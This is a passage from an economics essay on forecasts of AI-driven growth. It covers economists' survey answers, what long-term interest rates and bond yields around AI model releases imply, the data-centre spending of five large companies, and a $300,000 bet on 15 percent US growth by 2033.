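| Economists' answers | Average probability | Median growth, 2025–2029 | Median growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
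| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Unconditional | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The conditional forecasts for 2025–2029 add up to the unconditional one:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

The close match is partly luck, because the sum mixes average probabilities with median growth rates. But the sum does show how economists can expect both large advances in AI and nearly normal growth. They think the advances will probably happen but will add at most about one percentage point to growth.

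The first growth forecast runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. The 3.3 percent is therefore a forecast of growth in the years leading up to very capable AI. The first of those five years was also over or nearly over when people answered. If the economy grew 2 percent in 2025, it would have to average 3.6 percent over the other four years to average 3.3 percent over all five.

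The next growth question covers 2045–2049, which leaves out the fifteen years when AI that arrived in 2030 would probably have its largest effect. One economist wrote that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if the boom came in the early 2040s and industries had already adopted the technology. A forecast of 3.5 percent for 2045–2049 is therefore compatible with an earlier boom. Karger and colleagues give a 2050 GDP of $54.7 trillion in the rapid scenario, 25 percent above the unconditional figure, but they assume that growth changes linearly between the two periods.

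The income forecasts are better evidence on this point because they are for the level of income in 2050, which would reflect any earlier boom. The median economist expects the median household to earn $100,000 that year under rapid progress and $93,175 unconditionally, after inflation. If a boom raised the median household's income by only 7 percent, most of its benefits would have to go to other people.

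### The range of answers

Karger and colleagues also asked each person for a growth rate they thought had a one in ten chance of being too high (the 10th percentile) and one they thought had a one in ten chance of being too low (the 90th percentile). The brackets below give the median of each.

| Group | Average probability of rapid progress | Growth 2025–2029 if rapid | Growth 2045–2049 if rapid |
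|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 18.1% | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

Economists' unconditional ranges are narrower, at 1.0 to 4.0 percent for the late 2020s and 0.4 to 5.0 percent for the late 2040s. So the typical economist gives growth above 7 percent a one in ten chance only if AI progress is rapid. Even growth of 3.5 percent would be high by recent standards. Karger and colleagues note in a summary that the last ten-year period in which the US grew faster than that was 1992–2001.

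Some respondents' forecasts were far from the medians. About a quarter of economists and over a third of AI experts expected growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 under rapid progress. The economists in this group had a median forecast that 46.6 percent of adults will be in the labour force in 2050, against 58 percent for the other economists. One economist put the upper limit on growth at around 20 percent. Another gave 20 percent as the best case for the late 2040s and −100 percent as the worst, a catastrophe that ends economic activity.

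### Jobs and wealth

| Economists' median forecasts | Latest figure when asked | 2050, slow | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share of income | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Economists expect rapid AI progress to push people out of the labour force much more than into unemployment. They forecast a labour force participation rate (first row) 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, and an unemployment rate of 6 percent rather than 5 percent. Karger and colleagues attribute the participation gap to AI. With about 270 million US adults, the gap is 11 million people, which they round to 10 million.

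That estimate is sensitive to both the weighting and the baseline. Reweighting to correct for who answered lowered the median economist's forecast for the rapid scenario from 58 percent to 55, a change nearly as large as the predicted effect of AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62.1 percent in the late 2040s, well above even the economists' slow scenario. Compared with that baseline, rapid progress would mean about 19 million fewer workers, though AI would not account for the whole difference. The typical economist also sees a one in ten chance that participation falls below 45.5 percent, which would put tens of millions of people out of the labour force.

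The richest tenth of US households last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939. Superforecasters expect rapid AI progress to have almost no effect on this share, forecasting 75.0 percent in the rapid scenario and 74.5 percent unconditionally.

### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's 2025 conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about how capable AI will become. Researchers can test this by asking forecasters to predict growth assuming a given level of AI capability.

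If one repeatedly drew a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's forecast for that scenario, the growth rates would vary for four reasons. A standard formula splits the variance among them. Karger and colleagues combine the slow and moderate scenarios here because they asked for percentiles only in the rapid and unconditional cases.

The last column of the table shows their example of two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't. Both are fairly sure what growth would be in each scenario.

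| Reason the growth rates vary | Economists, 2025–2029 | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person is unsure about growth even when the scenario is known | 78.7% | 7.8% |
| People disagree about growth in the same scenario | 16.1% | 3.1% |
| Each person is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 78% |
| People disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 11% |

The main question for A and B is which scenario will happen, but this hardly matters for real economists, because most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth, whatever happens to AI. The second and fourth rows measure disagreement between people. Disagreement about the economy is about fifty times as large as disagreement about AI, which is the opposite of Cunningham's conclusion.

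The ratio is so lopsided because of how the fourth row works:

disagreement about AI = (growth if rapid − growth if not)² × variance of the probabilities people give

The published figures imply a growth gap of about one percentage point. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more, but with so small a gap, this disagreement changes their growth forecasts very little. The second and fourth rows would be equal only if the gap were about 7 points. The result therefore mainly reflects how little economists expect rapid progress to affect growth.

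A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability unconditionally forecast 2.6 percent growth for 2025–2029, while the rest forecast 2.2 percent. Conditional on rapid progress, the first group forecast 3.3 percent and the second 3.5 percent.

### How far the method affects the result

Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17 and 60 percent. Karger and colleagues merged it with the moderate scenario, so they count this disagreement about AI as disagreement about growth. The effect is small because the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points of growth. By a rough calculation, the merger accounts for one or two of the 16.1 percentage points.

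The fitted curves are a bigger problem. Karger and colleagues fitted a normal distribution, or bell curve, to each person's percentiles for GDP growth. But someone who expects either 2 or 8 percent growth has a forecast with two humps, which a single bell curve can't represent. Karger and colleagues removed a person's answers when the fitted curves contradicted each other by implying a negative variance for the slow and moderate scenarios. This excluded 7 percent of economists for 2025–2029 and 16 percent for 2045–2049. By a rough calculation, it would also have excluded both A and B if they had submitted percentiles like everyone else. The method therefore tends to discard people whose growth forecasts depend most on the scenario, which makes disagreement about AI look smaller than it is.

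Karger and colleagues also cap growth forecasts at 10 percent in this analysis, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate the variance. A forecast of 30 percent counts as 10. The cap hides forecasts of the explosive growth discussed in earlier sections, but it probably doesn't favour their side of the argument with Cunningham, because disagreement about the economy would look even larger without it. For example, if 5 percent of economists expected 30 percent growth under rapid progress and the rest expected 3.3 percent, the cap would shrink the measured disagreement about growth in that scenario 16-fold.

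The scenarios are vague. The rapid one has no upper limit, so one respondent could imagine AI that barely meets the description while another imagines something far beyond it. Karger and colleagues would count the resulting difference in growth forecasts as economic disagreement. They acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This only partly resolves the problem. If many respondents assumed weaker robots, their forecasts are for less capable AI than the scenario describes, and growth of 3.3 percent is less surprising.

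The figures for 2045–2049 can't settle the argument, because the scenarios fix AI's abilities only for 2030. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in every scenario. Another thought AI in 2030 would have very little bearing on AI in 2050. Disagreements about growth in the late 2040s may well come from different expectations of what AI will be able to do by then.

Cunningham was also writing about a different group of people. Karger and colleagues' result holds for the economists they surveyed and for growth up to 2030. The published forecasts that Cunningham collected range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, and much of that spread does come from different assumptions about AI, as with Acemoglu and Epoch AI. But Erdil and Besiroglu think growth above 30 percent is about as likely as not once AI can do nearly all tasks, while the median economist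 in the survey expects 3.5 percent after AI surpasses people at most of them. Even allowing for the difference between "most" and "nearly all", a gap that large must come partly from different views about economics.

### Why the forecasts stay near 3 percent

Besides slow diffusion, economists mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration, all of which could offset gains from AI. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others worried that rapid progress could cause unrest, or lead enough people to stop working to reduce output.

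The economists' forecasts rely on AI spreading slowly. In 2024, generative AI assisted about 3 percent of US work hours. For 2030, the median economist expects 8 percent in the slow scenario and 24 percent in the rapid one. The formula behind Anthropic's scenarios gives a rough check on whether the growth forecasts fit these figures. If people use AI for 16 more of every 100 work hours and are 57 percent more productive when they do, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 4.4 percent (0.6 × 0.16 × 0.45), or 0.9 points a year over five years. The economists' TFP forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 1.0 point a year. Their growth forecasts are therefore consistent with their forecasts of AI use, and the doubtful part is how much they assume people will use AI.

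The forecast that AI would assist with only about a quarter of working hours is doubtful, because the rapid scenario describes AI that does the work of programmers, paralegals and call-centre staff as cheaply and reliably as they do. Hours of assistance do leave out full automation, since a company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI would have no working hours left for AI to assist. Even so, Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches growth of about 15 percent without any robots.

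Slow diffusion is a reasonable argument for modest growth around 2030 but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when firms would have had 15 years or more to adopt the technology and economists expect it to assist 62 percent of work hours. Jones and Tonetti offer the best argument for modest growth at that point, which is that the tasks AI can't do limit growth in everything else. This argument is weaker in the rapid scenario because robots also do most physical work, which leaves fewer slow tasks. Land, energy and a preference for human service could still limit growth, but few of the economists' main reasons involve limits like these.

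Karger and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that respondents may have stayed too close to the chart of past growth that the survey showed next to each question. Superforecasters gave historical trends as their main reason. Relying on past trends serves forecasters well in ordinary times, but it is much less useful for a scenario chosen because it would break with the past.

### Other polls and a later panel

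The Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago polls prominent economists, including several Nobel laureates. Such economists are nearly absent from Karger and colleagues' sample. The center asked whether adopting AI would substantially increase the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. According to Karger and colleagues, most respondents were unsure how large the effect would be but agreed that AI would raise productivity.

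Agreement with such a statement is hard to interpret because "substantial" could mean half a percentage point to one economist and five to another, and each makes their own assumption about how good AI will be. Their comments show that they read the question differently. Acemoglu wrote that applications able to raise growth substantially didn't exist yet. Chad Syverson of Chicago expected substantial gains but thought official statistics would probably understate them at first. James Stock of Harvard answered about national income, which includes company profits, and was less confident about the effect on personal income.

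The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey with monthly questions for economists, computer scientists and people who work on AI. In February 2026 it gave the panel a shorter version of the same questionnaire. The panel's median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in Karger and colleagues' sample. For 2025–2029, the panel's economists forecast 3.0 percent growth under rapid progress, slightly below the 3.3 percent in Karger and colleagues' sample, and the same 2.5 percent unconditionally. For 2045–2049, their forecast under rapid progress was slightly higher than that sample's, at 4.0 percent. Computer scientists on the panel expected 5.5 percent, with only half of adults still in the labour force by 2050. The panel has different members, so the differences don't necessarily mean that anyone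 changed their mind.

Both surveys closed before AI systems solved a series of long-open problems in mathematics later in 2026. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, so economists would probably now give that scenario less than a 38.6 percent chance. Even if they doubled the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent and lowered the chance of the slow scenario to 25 percent, the sum of their own growth forecasts for 2025–2029, weighted by the probability of each scenario, would rise only from 2.5 to 2.6 percent.

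## What interest rates and AI investment imply

Surveys record what people say they expect, and what they do with their money provides further evidence. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save for that year, and a company that expects no demand for AI has no reason to build data centres. Economists have therefore used interest rates and company spending to estimate how much growth investors and managers expect from AI. Private bets also provide evidence of expectations, and the next section covers one on 15 percent growth by 2033.

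### Why growth and danger both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be very high if investors expected transformative AI. They define transformative AI as AI that either pushes world economic growth above 30 percent a year or wipes out humanity.

Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to lend $100 for a year. She is a little impatient, so she wants $101 back even if nothing else changes. If she expects to spend 10 percent more next year, an extra dollar will also matter less to her then. How much less depends on a number called γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth 1/1.10 as much to someone who spends 10 percent more, so Nadia wants another 10 percent. She also wants compensation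 for the chance that she won't be alive to spend the money. Together:

1 + real rate = (1 + impatience) × (1 + expected growth)^γ ÷ (1 − yearly risk of death)

For small numbers this is roughly:

real rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of death

Nadia lends if the market interest rate is above this level and borrows if it is below. If most people think as she does, the market rate settles near it.

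With impatience of 1 percent and γ at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, growth of 10 percent gives 11 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Economists disagree about the value of γ. If it is 0.5, raising expected growth from 2 to 10 percent adds 4 percentage points to the real rate instead of 8.

A 3 percent yearly risk of human extinction adds about 3 percentage points to interest rates, because no one would be left to spend the savings. If people thought humanity had a 50 percent chance of dying out next year, they would want $20 back on a $10 loan. One person's risk of dying hardly affects rates, because heirs can spend the money. A disaster that people expect to survive lowers rates, because they save more to live on afterwards.

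### How much AI would have to move rates

In a January 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues put forecasts of AI into a version of this rule. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises growth to 30 percent a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3.1 points |
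| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

In every row, the rise is close to the average yearly chance that such AI arrives. A 50 percent chance over ten years, for example, is about 7 percent a year. If the AI arrives, a bond that pays out in 30 years becomes nearly worthless to its owner, whether the result is extinction or a boom. After extinction nobody can spend the money, and after ten years of 30 percent growth people are 14 times richer and hardly need it. Changing the chance of extinction from 0 to 100 percent moves the model's rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent, so a high rate wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

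In the model, a modest chance of a growth boom can also be hard to detect in interest rates. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth and a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth has an average forecast of 4.8 percent, which implies an interest rate of 5.8 percent under the simple rule. But almost all of a 30-year bond's value to this investor comes from the scenarios without a boom, so in the full calculation the chance of a boom adds only about 0.35 percentage points to a 30-year rate of 3 percent.

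The real yield on 30-year US government bonds rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.7 percent in May 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). AI probably did not cause the whole rise, but if it did, the rise would match the 20 percent row. Chow and colleagues attribute a 2-point rise during 2022 mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about AI's effect on rates, and one governor's argument that tariffs and other fiscal policies were pushing the underlying rate down. The yield's level is even less informative than its change, because the model predicts 2.8 percent with no AI.

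Yields of 2.7 percent are still very hard to reconcile with investors believing that explosive growth within ten years is as likely as not. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates.

### Evidence from past rates

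Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, Britain, Australia and Canada with how fast each economy then grew. Over 10, 15 and 20 years, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. At the end of 2022 the US 10-year real rate was 1.6 percent, which under the historical pattern would imply growth of 2.6 percent a year over the next decade. Chow and colleagues warn against taking this figure seriously. The periods overlap, the four economies tend to grow together, and other things that affect rates, such as ageing populations, changed over the same years.

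They also used professional forecasts of growth and inflation covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, expecting 10 percent growth instead of 2 would raise rates by about 4 points. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, and no growth forecast in the data was close to 10 percent. Real rates in the inflation-linked data never passed 5 percent, so extending the relationship from ordinary growth to an AI boom relies on theory.

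The evidence on extinction risk is more indirect, since nobody can measure how that risk has changed. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings suggest that people who expect shorter lives invest less in the future, though neither measures an interest rate.

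### Do investors think about it?

Market prices can't reflect a possibility that no trader has considered. One commenter on the 2023 essay doubted that trading firms included any probability of transformative AI in their spreadsheets. Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who noticed such a large mistake could make a lot of money. If long-term rates should be 3 percentage points higher, investors who bet against US government bonds maturing in more than ten years could make about $1 trillion in total.

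A bet on rising interest rates might take years to pay off, though. Another commenter pointed out that Jane Street, a large trading firm, doesn't make multi-year bets on interest rates. By the time the money arrives, the winner might also be dead or so rich that extra money hardly matters. Chow and colleagues answer that the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be long before the AI arrives. Someone who doubts that can still borrow cheaply and spend the money now. If enough people did so, rates would rise, but a few people with ordinary credit limits can't move a market worth trillions of dollars.

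The commenters also argued over Covid-19. Some users of the same forum had spent weeks preparing for a pandemic before US share prices began to crash on 20 February 2020. Other commenters replied that cases started to spread in several countries outside China at about that time, so investors may have been waiting reasonably for evidence.

By 2026 investors are unlikely to have overlooked AI, since so much of the stock market depends on it. But an analyst can study Microsoft's cloud revenue closely without considering whether the whole economy could grow 30 percent a year.

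### Who gets richer

The rule treats everyone as one saver, but if only a few people expect to gain from AI, the rest still need to save. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates depend most on wealthy people, the people who would gain. They also argue that growth above 30 percent would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy.

The second reply is weak. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, output grows by 18 percent a year after wages have collapsed. A worker who expects that future should save as much as possible, which pushes rates down. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model with unequal households by Caleb Maresca of New York University. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, yet the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. In Maresca's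 earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and rates rise substantially beforehand. Changing how the gains are shared reversed the effect on rates, so its direction isn't safe to assume.

Many households also can't borrow as much as they would like, so they can't respond to good news by spending more today. Chow and colleagues show that in a benchmark model, these borrowing limits lower the interest rate by a constant amount but don't change how it responds to growth. The model assumes that each household's income stays equally risky whatever happens to the economy, which would not hold if AI threatened millions of jobs.

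Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth can take different forms. A tenth identical car adds little to anyone's life, but a drug that added twenty healthy years would be worth saving for. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI keeps producing new goods this valuable, rapid growth might not raise rates at all, though the risk of extinction still would. Growth might also not raise rates if people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. A comment on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that in the past, new goods have slowed the fall in the value of extra spending without stopping it. That seems the better guess for AI too, and it would mean a smaller rise in rates than the simple rule predicts.

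### Yields around new AI models

Another approach is to watch how bond yields move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

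The simple rule predicts that interest rates rise after good news about AI. Taken literally, the rule would mean that the average AI release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations for the fall in rates. AI news may shift wealth towards shareholders and away from the households that buy bonds, as in Maresca's model. It may enrich people who save a lot. It may also make the US government look more likely to repay its debts.

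They checked the result against other dates, such as Federal Reserve meetings, and removed up to three releases at a time. The direction of the effect stayed the same. But 30 releases in three years is a small sample, and yields began moving before the releases. The study is decent evidence that AI news affects bond prices, but it doesn't show what investors expect to happen.

### What five companies are spending

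Spending on data centres comes from a much smaller group of people. Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 collected figures, in billions of dollars, on the capital spending of the five largest builders of them.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
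| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

The 2025 total equals 1.2 percent of US GDP, and the 2026 forecast equals 2.4 percent. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5 percent in the late 1990s. The totals are worldwide and include things like Amazon's warehouses. The 2026 row comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts. None of them has published a formal forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that row from signed contracts, leases and statements about demand.

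They then ask how much more productive AI must have become for this spending to break even. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that in 2022 the companies were only replacing what wore out. Spending of $155 billion then implies a stock of 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. In their model, if AI becomes x times as productive, companies want x times as much equipment. They buy it all in the first year and replace a quarter of it in each of the next three:

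total spending = 620 × (x − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × x

Setting the total to $2,452 billion, the sum for 2024–2027, gives x = 2.7. So the managers are spending as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive.

The real spending comes mostly at the end of the period, which would put x between 3.4 and 5.0, according to slides by Wachter and Wachter. But managers may be buying equipment partly because they hope for another jump later. If they already gave a second jump of the same size a 50 percent chance, the model's formulas would lower x to about 1.9. The estimate also holds the cost of capital fixed.

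The managers could also be wrong. Telecoms firms laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed. Companies in a winner-take-all race can each invest as if they will win, and together build too much. Wachter and Wachter tested this by treating every company as the future sole survivor. The boom each would need ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. The spending therefore isn't modest for any of them, but the test doesn't establish that the customers will come. Wachter and Wachter write that if the boom fails to appear, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

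### From one sector to GDP

In the model, AI starts as 3.1 percent of the economy and the other sectors gain nothing directly. The extra GDP is therefore roughly:

3.1% × (AI's productivity multiple − 1)

A multiple of 2.7 adds about 5 percent. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that AI has a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about a yes-or-no event; spending to 2027 doesn't determine it.

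| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | AI's share of output | Extra GDP | Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 6.8 points |

The last column compounds the gains over seven years, and all the gains assume that companies have finished adjusting their equipment. The average gain, weighted by each scenario's probability, is about 26 percent, much closer to the extreme case in Anthropic's scenarios (32 percent) than to the substantial one (8 percent). Even the moderate gain is several times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71 percent over ten years. But "singularity" is a misleading name for the last scenario, because growth never comes near 30 percent a year and doesn't keep accelerating.

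Wachter and Wachter also give a long-term growth rate of about 7 percent a year for the AI sector, which GDP growth approaches only as AI becomes nearly the whole economy. They derive this rate from stock market data. Dividends on large US companies are about 1 percent of share prices, and investors seem to require a return of about 8 percent a year, so they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Matching this in the model requires a 4 percent chance each year after 2030 of another jump. If share prices are too high, so is the growth forecast. In 44 percent of the simulated futures there is no jump between 2030 and 2050, and in the moderate scenario AI adds an average of only 30 percent to GDP by 2050.

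### Why spending can boom while rates stay low

A productivity boom can be worth trillions to five companies and still raise interest rates only slightly. Suppose everyone believed the three scenarios and their probabilities, γ were 1, the gains were permanent and no more jumps came after 2030. By the same calculation as for the 10 percent boom, the 30-year real rate would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. Wachter and Wachter estimate a smaller rise of about half a point if people are moderately risk-averse, because uncertainty makes them want safe assets. Faster growth would also make US government debt safer, which could lower the observed yield by another 0.2 to 0.4 points. The huge spending on AI and the ordinary bond yields can therefore both be reasonable.

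The spending figures are well below what human-level AI would call for. Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could add about $52 trillion a year to output, if it is like adding 300 million workers who each produce $175,000. That is 22 times what the AI sector produces after the first jump in the model. Reaching that output would take about three more jumps, one more than the singularity scenario has. Companies might build much faster if they were sure of such AI, but they have to wait for chips, power plants and grid connections, so a limited buildout is only weak evidence that they doubt it.

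Bond yields depend on expected growth and extinction risk, and only indirectly on what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median economist's growth forecast for the late 2040s is only about one percentage point higher if AI progress is rapid. An investor who agreed, and was certain of that progress, would want an interest rate only about one point higher. Today's yields are therefore poor evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. They are mainly evidence against the kind of boom Erdil and Besiroglu describe arriving soon, and only if bondholders expect a share of it.

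## Moll against MacAskill: a bet on 15 percent growth by 2033

Several people at AI companies have forecast specific growth rates, often far higher than bond yields suggest bondholders expect. In August 2026 five people bet a total of $300,000 on whether US output per person would rise by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033.

### Growth rates from AI companies

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. In the August 2025 interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, reminded Amodei that he had talked about 10 percent a year. Amodei replied "Yeah" and went on to describe relatives who had died of diseases that doctors could cure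 a few years later. Amodei's optimism assumes AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a data center". He expects this within a few years, Patel reports in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. That AI would still have to spread through the economy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". The quote is from the chapter on the step from AGI to superintelligence, so he was assuming AI well beyond human level.

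In mid-August 2026 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Elon Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 percent a year. But in the quoted words Douglas doesn't say how often the economy would double. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of 15 percent a year, the top of Amodei's range.

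Musk had already gone further on 24 December 2025, when he wrote, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, "Double-digit growth is coming within 12 to 18 months." He added that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence" is a proxy for economic growth. Jones and Tonetti's weak links give a reason to think it isn't. Musk's double-digit prediction can be tested, unlike claims that growth "could" reach some rate. Its window runs from late December 2026 to June 2027, and the latest quarter's annual rate was 4.3 percent.

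Such forecasts predate ChatGPT. Marginal Revolution's *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) quotes the AI researcher Mohammad Bavarian, who thought US growth could rise to more than 20 percent in ten years as AI demos turned into real products. Four years later, US growth is still within its previous range.

### Five assumptions

Ben Moll is an economist at the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas now leads work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think its capabilities are already exploding. But they call growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They say they are not making a forecast, which is hard to reconcile with "extremely unlikely" and with the $40,000 Moll has staked. Their baseline is above the 3.5 percent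 that the median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress.

Moll and Imas accept that an ordinary textbook growth model can produce an explosion from harmless-looking numbers. Their objection is that such models quietly assume five things, all of which have to hold:

1. Firms automate work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
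3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

The assumption about spending applies the weak-link argument to what customers buy. Moll and Imas's examples of what could stay expensive are messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and goods whose value depends on a person being involved. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that goods of this last kind would stay scarce because people are scarce. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel wondered whether they could ever be a big part of an economy in which machines build the factories and do the research. His doubt is reasonable, but measured growth depends on where people spend their money, and a machine sector with very large output and very low prices could still account for a small share of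 spending.

The worry that automation will leave too few buyers goes back at least to the writer Martin Ford. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, from the newsletter Ghosts of Electricity, quotes his argument that mass-market production must decline once automation goes far enough, because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. Imas, who writes the newsletter, thinks job losses could hold growth near the low end of forecasts, but that output would shrink only under extreme assumptions.

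The other two conditions are less necessary than Moll and Imas suggest. A cyber incident that cost 1 percent of GDP would hardly matter in a year of 15 percent growth, so only an enormous one would stop a boom. Growth that fast doesn't strictly require explosive progress in technology either. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth reaches 18 percent a year purely because machines build more machines. Anthropic's extreme scenario, which Moll and Imas cite as reaching double-digit growth, gets almost none of that growth from faster research in the wider economy, though it probably needs AI that improves itself.

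The essay ends with reasons why AI insiders might expect too much. They may generalise from their own surroundings, reason towards what they want to be true, or be swayed by elegant mathematics. Any of these could be right, but economists may also generalise from their own experience, since most of them have spent their careers looking at data showing 2 percent growth.

### What the other side replies

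One reply is that growth can reach double digits well short of full automation. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that in its GATE model, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it has automated roughly 50 to 70 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI also does 30 percent of the economy's tasks, and growth is about 15 percent. The two models are quite different, but both assume that investors will supply a huge amount of capital very quickly, which Moll and Imas doubt.

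In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-author, cites the same past accelerations as Davidson and adds that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up. Those countries were copying existing technology, so this is weak evidence about growth at the technological frontier. But it does show that a country can build roads, factories and power plants fast enough for 10 percent growth, which partly answers people who think construction alone rules that out.

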